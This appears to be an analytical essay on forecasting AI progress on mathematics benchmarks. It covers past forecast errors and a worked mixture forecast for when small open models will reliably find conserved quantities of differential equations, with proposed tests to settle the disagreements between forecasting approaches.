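Forecasts about famous open problems were the least accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In an earlier survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

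A few forecasters instead expected faster progress than occurred. Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025.

### How strong is the evidence of bias?

These forecasts arguably provide only a few independent pieces of evidence, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and led to the Olympiad gold. A forecaster who underestimated those improvements would be wrong on all four.

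If the four tournament results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and their view of AI would look indefensible. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the two figures are 1 in 500 and about 1 in 12. For each group, the true chance is between the two figures, probably nearer the higher one. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic, but the experts may have been only moderately unlucky.

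Scoring every question in a tournament is the best answer to the objection that people write only about forecasts that went wrong. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts for 69 AI questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He found the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell and tested whether the percentiles were spread evenly. They showed no sign of bias over the whole set.

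But this balance came from errors that cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new papers. They slightly overestimated economic measures too, though chance could explain that. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are good indicators of AI progress. For instance, the computing questions included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers over a few months depends on conference deadlines. So benchmark scores also rose faster than forecasters expected in a tournament that nobody had selected for its surprises. The finding is old, however, since most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. An analysis of 64 earlier AI questions had found weak signs of the opposite bias.

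On average, the tournament's crowd did only a little better than an even spread of probability over the whole permitted range, and much worse than it did on other subjects. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be badly wrong, with the result falling below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Even a forecaster who expects higher scores than the crowd does should therefore leave room for much slower progress.

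### Centre and width

Errors in predicted scores are hard to apply to the question of when an ability becomes standard, because that question is about dates. Some of the forecasts can be converted to dates by finding when models reached the predicted score.

| Forecast | Predicted date | When models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021: 52% on MATH | June 2025 | Between June 2022 and June 2023 |
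| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath | December 2026 | By December 2025 |
| Todd, 2025: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro | December 2026 | By December 2025 |
| AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | December 2025 | About April 2026 |
| Cotra, 2026: 169 on Epoch's index | December 2026 | By early November 2026 |

The early forecasts missed by much more than the late one. Hypermind's forecasters expected their score to take nearly four years, and it took less than two. Todd expected each of his scores to take 16 months, and neither took more than about four. By contrast, the SWE-bench score took only about a third longer than forecast.

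The illustrative curve for benchmark lifetimes has a median of 24 months and a sigma of 0.8, so its 80% interval runs from about 9 to 67 months. It gives only a 4% chance of a wait of six months or less, a quarter of the median, yet both of Todd's forecasts missed by at least a factor of four. Raising sigma to 1.0 would double that chance to 8%, while lowering the median to 16 months without changing sigma would raise it to 11%.

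Moving the centre of the curve earlier fits the record better than widening the curve equally on both sides, because widening also adds probability to very long waits, which are rare in the record. They may be rare partly because the longest waits have not ended yet, while cases where a score was reached several years earlier than forecast are already visible. The late tail should therefore stay long, even though recent results give little direct support for it.

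How far to move the centre of a forecast depends on how the forecaster chose it. Someone who relied on intuition, or on the pace of progress before 2024, has good reason to move it a long way forward. The largest errors came from people who hadn't fitted the recent trend on a logit scale, so someone who has already done this should move the centre much less, to avoid correcting for the same error twice. Forecasters can easily overcorrect, as did the survey respondents who overestimated FrontierMath by ten points after seeing o3's score.

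These adjustments apply to the best score any model achieves, because nearly all of the forecasts were about that score. None of these exercises scored predictions of how soon a cheap model would catch up, or of when a model would give the right answer every time. Forecasters have no comparable record for estimating their bias on those dates, so they should use wider intervals and be more hesitant to move their central estimate earlier.

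## What each view predicts for differential equations, and what would settle the disagreement

Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast of when general models would master differential equations. We can still work out what each of the four approaches would have implied in the past, then apply them to a harder class of problem. The dates and probabilities we assign to each approach are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

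### When general models mastered textbook equations

The look back concerns when a language model first achieved general success on textbook equations, defined as solving 90% of them with one attempt at each and no code. *SciBench* (2023) provides early scores on 55 problems with numerical answers from a standard textbook, *Elementary Differential Equations and Boundary Value Problems*. Without code or worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 6%, GPT-4 32%, and GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, 46%.

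DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, solved 94% of the unaltered problems that Shalyt and colleagues collected. Some of those problems come from mathematics olympiads, so R1 could probably solve more than 90% of plain textbook equations too. Language models therefore most likely first achieved general success in the winter of 2024–25, give or take several months.

### From December 2019

The specialist network was the main evidence in 2019, and it was useful mainly to forecasters who start from tuned results. They might have allowed a year for a specialist to reach 90% with one answer per problem, then a lag before general models caught up. The forecast would be the end of 2023 with a three-year lag or the end of 2026 with a six-year lag, and nothing known at the time favoured either lag.

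There was even less evidence for the other approaches to use. None of the ten benchmarks in the table of lifetimes existed yet, and general models could hardly attempt the task, so forecasters had no starting date to count from and no scores to extrapolate. A sceptic who agreed with Davis might have said "after 2030". A sensible forecaster in 2019 would have spread the probability over ten years or more.

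### From mid-2022

Forecasters had much more evidence by the middle of 2022. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's Minerva on 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses, including a course on differential equations. Minerva solved 17.6% of the problems when it gave one answer to each. PaLM, the general model that Google trained further on mathematical text to make Minerva, solved 7.1%.

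A trend forecaster could have applied the rate of progress on MATH to differential equations. The best single-answer score on MATH had risen from 6.9% to 33.6% in 15 months, a gain of 1.92 logits. At that rate, going from 17.6% to 90% on differential equations, a gain of 3.74 logits, would have taken 29 months, until late 2024. With the slowdown that Steinhardt expected, it would have taken until mid-2026. The Metaculus forecasts he quoted in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* were also cautious. They predicted 83% on MATH in 2024 and 88% in 2025, but the best score passed 90% in September 2024.

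In mid-2022, a forecaster relying on benchmark lifetimes would have seen that models had not yet saturated MMLU after 21 months or MATH after 15. They could reasonably have predicted a median wait of three years, until mid-2025.

The tuned results suggested a shorter lag than they had in 2019. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that extra training on MATH problems improved PaLM but not Minerva, so better general training data had apparently provided the same benefit as tuning. They also found no clear drop in Minerva's accuracy when they reworded 20 problems it could solve or changed the numbers, which is some evidence against the sceptics' view.

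| View | Median from December 2019 | Median from mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned results | End of 2023 to end of 2026 | End of 2024 |
| Benchmark lifetimes | No date | Mid-2025 |
| Measured trends | No date | Late 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Doubts about scores | After 2030 | 2028 |

Three of the four medians from 2022 are close to the actual date, but this is weak evidence for those views because it's easy to choose reasonable-looking numbers when you know the answer. The trend estimate is the hardest to adjust in hindsight because it comes from published scores, but changing the assumed slowdown still moves it by more than a year and a half.

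### Scoring a forecast of a date

A better comparison would score each forecaster's whole distribution. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) does this with the *integrated Brier score* for forecasts of the season's first hard freeze in Norway and nearby areas. At each checkpoint, the forecast probability that the event has not yet happened is compared with the outcome, which is 1 if it hasn't happened and 0 if it has. The score is the sum of the squared differences over all checkpoints, so lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their true beliefs.

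Here are two invented forecasts from mid-2022, restated as the chance that general models have already succeeded. This doesn't change the score.

| By the end of | Trend forecaster | Sceptic | Had it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | 3% | No |
| 2024 | 50% | 8% | Unclear |
| 2025 | 70% | 15% | Yes |
| 2026 | 80% | 25% | Yes |
| 2027 | 87% | 35% | Yes |

Leaving out the unclear checkpoint, the trend forecaster scores 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.13², or 0.19, and the sceptic scores 1.71. At the end of 2023, however, the sceptic had the better score. Scoring forecasts before the event happens favours people who predicted late dates, including those who turn out to be badly wrong.

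### How the rules would have moved the date

Letting models use code would probably have brought the date forward by only a few months. In *SciBench*, Python raised GPT-4's score on the textbook from 30% to 44% when the prompt included worked examples, but it raised GPT-4 Turbo's only from 32% to 34%. The Wolfram Language didn't help, and it lowered Claude 2's average over all subjects by nearly 7 points, perhaps because of syntax errors. The software could already solve most textbook equations, but models weren't yet good at using it. They had improved by early 2025, when they barely needed the software to solve these equations.

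Counting a problem as solved if any of 50 checked answers was right would have made a larger difference. A medium-sized version of Minerva solved 27.6% of MATH with one answer per problem and 84.5% when any of 256 answers could be the right one. Some of those successes reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the score without them was above 68%. A rise from 27.6% to 68% is 1.7 logits, or about 13 months of progress at the 2021–22 rate. Allowing 50 answers would raise the score less than allowing 256, so the first general success under this rule probably came sometime in 2024.

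Requiring models to solve altered problems would have delayed the date. The best score on differential equations with their variants was 79.9% in 2025, which is 0.8 logits short of 90%. Even improving at half the pace seen between GPT-4o and o4-mini, leading models would have closed that gap in about six months, around the end of 2025, though nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

### A harder class of problem

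The search for conserved quantities is a better subject for a forward forecast, because the best published score of any general model is far below 90%. The rules also need care here, because *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022), a paper on finding conservation laws by machine learning, lists five definitions of a conserved quantity. Under the loosest ones, such quantities exist near almost every point of any smooth system, so the test has to require a formula rather than ask only whether a conserved quantity exists.

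The forecast therefore uses new nonlinear systems in two variables, generated the same way as Zhong and colleagues' hard set. A model gets one attempt at each system and can't run code. It must give an explicit formula in named functions. The formula may include time but can't be constant, and a program must confirm that its derivative along the system's solutions is zero. The forecast is for the date when a small open model, one that fits on a consumer graphics card, first scores 90%, which would make the ability a standard baseline.

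Here is one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, with D = t(x² + 1) + eᵗ:

x' = yeᵗ(1 − t)(x² + 1)/D

y' = −y(x² + 1 + eᵗ)/D

The quantity x + yeᵗ never changes. Its derivative is x' + y'eᵗ + yeᵗ, which equals yeᵗ/D times

(1 − t)(x² + 1) − (x² + 1 + eᵗ) + t(x² + 1) + eᵗ

and everything in this expression cancels. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reasoned about the system at length without proposing any formula, while the specialist found the right one. But the answer is much shorter than the problem, as Davis complained of the 2019 integrals. The recipe allows at most six operations in the hidden formula, so a solver that guesses short formulas and differentiates them has a fair chance. Research problems offer no such guarantee.

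### Whether leading models can already do it

There is perhaps a 65% chance that a leading model would pass this test today. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released at the end of September 2025, scored 42.8%. Open models were then about three months behind, so the leading models had probably reached that level by July 2025. Going from 42.8% to 90% requires a gain of 2.49 logits. FrontierMath scores rose by about 0.17 logits for each point on Epoch AI's index, which was rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, leading models would have passed 90% after about 13 months, in August 2026.

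A reasoning model can also check its guesses by differentiating them, so it may test dozens of solutions in one attempt. Newer models should be less likely than DeepSeek to run out of tokens.

However, the estimate starts from a single general model and takes its rate from a different benchmark. The illustrative curve for benchmark lifetimes, which has a median of two years, gives only a 25% chance that models passed within the 14 months since DeepSeek's release. But this curve doesn't account for the score, so it deserves less weight than the trend.

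### Combining the four views

To combine the views, a forecaster can treat them as rival hypotheses and average their probabilities:

F(t) = sum of wᵢ × Fᵢ(t)

Fᵢ(t) is the probability under view i that the event happens by time t, and wᵢ is the weight on that view. The weights add up to 1. In this illustration, each Fᵢ is a log-normal curve that starts on 1 October 2025.

| View | Weight | Chance that a leading model already passes | Median date for a small open model | Sigma |
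|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trends | 40% | 80% | August 2027 | 0.4 |
| Tuned results | 20% | 80% | December 2027 | 0.6 |
| Benchmark lifetimes | 20% | 25% | June 2028 | 0.8 |
| Doubts about scores | 20% | 60% | June 2029 | 0.8 |

The trend date is August 2026 plus a year's lag. The lifetime date is October 2027, two years after the start, plus eight months. The tuned date is based on the assumption that a specialist passes in the first half of 2027 and small general models follow within the year. Sceptics may accept that leading models are now dependable, but they expect small ones to keep making slips. Trends get the most weight because they are based on scores on the task itself and did slightly better than the alternatives in past forecasts.

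By the start of December 2027, the four views give the event chances of 66%, 50%, 40% and 26%. The weighted average is a little under 50%, so the median falls in that month:

- There is a 10% chance that it happened by the end of October 2026.
- There is a 50% chance that it happens by December 2027.
- There is a 90% chance that it happens by July 2031.

The first date has already passed. The mixture gives a 13% chance that some small open model can already solve differential equations and nobody has noticed.

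Statisticians call this kind of average a *linear pool*, and it tends to be too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) attributes this to the pooling itself, which usually increases the spread. If one frost forecaster knows about the sea temperature and another knows about the wind, each may be calibrated, but averaging their probabilities doesn't produce the narrower forecast of someone who knows both.

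According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), a pooled forecast's excess width grows with the disagreement between the individual forecasts, although disagreement also makes the pool more accurate, all else being equal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, warns that the pool can instead stay overconfident when overconfident experts mostly agree. Many past forecasts of AI progress were too narrow, so some extra width seems welcome here.

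One can instead average the dates at each probability, which *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes as giving a sharper forecast. In this example, that gives November 2026, March 2028 and June 2031, so the choice of method hardly matters.

More elaborate methods use past forecasts to adjust the width of the combined forecast. In simulations by Cunen and colleagues, these methods worked well with 1,000 past cases, but with only 20, the versions with three adjustable parameters usually produced forecasts that were too narrow. Nobody has even 20 scored forecasts of when small models master a task, so the weights have to come from judgement. In the same simulations, when one source was much better than the other and there were few past cases, every combination did worse than the better source alone.

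### Which assumption matters most

| Assumptions | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | October 2026 | December 2027 | July 2031 |
| Equal weights | October 2026 | February 2028 | April 2032 |
| Sceptics' weight goes to trends | October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Trend view assumes half the rate of progress | January 2027 | January 2029 | September 2032 |

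The median depends most on the assumed rate of progress on this task. Halving that rate in the trend view doubles both the time leading models need and the lag of small models behind them, which delays the mixture's median by 13 months. A slower rate is plausible because developers have little reason to train models to find conserved quantities. The 90% date depends more on how much weight the forecaster gives the sceptics' view. Removing that view from the mixture brings the 90% date forward by 20 months but moves the median by less than three.

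### Updating after a test

A test would take few resources to run, and its result should change both the forecast dates and the weight on each view. Each view's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the result under that view.

Suppose that a leading model fails. The chance of this was 20% under the trend view, which had a weight of 0.4, so its share is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The shares of the tuned, lifetime and sceptical views are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.08. Dividing each share by the total, 0.35, gives new weights of 23%, 11%, 43% and 23%. If leading models fail, small ones presumably haven't passed either, so the forecaster also removes the probability assigned to dates before December 2026.

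| Result in December 2026 | New 50% date |
|---|---|
| A leading model passes | November 2027 |
| The best small open models fail | February 2028 |
| The leading models fail | June 2028 |

A pass by a leading model moves the median by only a month, because the mixture already gave a pass a high probability. A failure is more informative for the same reason. These figures depend only on whether a model passes, and including its score should move the dates further. A small model that fails with a score of 88% is probably months from passing, while one that scores 30% may be years away.

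The test should be large enough to distinguish a model that narrowly fails from one that passes. With 100 systems, a model whose true success rate is 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so it could easily score 87%. With 1,000 systems, the standard error falls below 1 point, and a program can generate that many with little effort.

### What would settle the disagreements

Forecasters disagree first about which past cases are comparable. Famous benchmarks may be a poor guide to a task that developers don't measure. Researchers could check by running old models on neglected tests, since many open models from 2023 onwards can still be downloaded. If scores on those tests passed 90% about two years after models first made serious attempts, the usual lifetimes would apply to obscure tasks too. If it took four years, forecasters should stop basing their dates on MMLU and GPQA. Running the same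 models on a new set of textbook equations would replace the rough date of winter 2024–25 with a measured one.

Whether the faster pace since 2024 will last is a separate disagreement that only later scores can settle. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 174 in November 2026. A year later it would be about 188 at the recent pace of 14 points a year, or about 180 at the old pace of 6. A score near 180 would be good evidence that the faster pace was temporary, while one near 188 would support the trend forecasters but couldn't show that the pace had changed for good.

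The importance of developers' incentives is easier to test. Researchers could train several small models on the same few hundred practice problems about conserved quantities. If their scores jumped from 40% to 90%, the models would already have had most of the ability, and the date would depend mainly on when a developer chose to include such problems in training. If the scores barely moved even after long training, the models would be missing something more basic, and it would make more sense to wait for better general models. A forecaster could also compare successive models that nobody has tuned for the task. If they improve at conserved quantities as fast as at calculus, incentives matter less than the pessimists think.

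The disagreement about reliability is partly about what "standard" should mean. No experiment can decide that, but one can show how much the definition matters. Each system of equations can be rewritten in many equivalent versions. For the weight on a spring, replacing x with 2u gives u' = y/2 and y' = −2u, and the conserved quantity becomes 4u² + y². A tester could require right answers to four such versions and record separately when models first pass this stricter test. The definition would matter little if small models passed it within a few months of the ordinary test, but if they took another two years, forecasters would need to publish a date for each test.

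Such a test needs new versions of its problems every time. *UGMathBench* reports an experiment in which a small Llama model was trained on questions from one version of the benchmark. As the share of those questions used in training rose from 5% to 20%, the gap between the model's average score and its score for getting every version right grew from 3.4 to 4.6 points. Shalyt and colleagues also recommend regenerating their problems before testing a new model. They found that models lose marks even when every added letter in a problem is replaced by 1, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. If a small model still lost marks this way on problems about conserved quantities, the sceptics would have a good reason to wait, whatever its average score.
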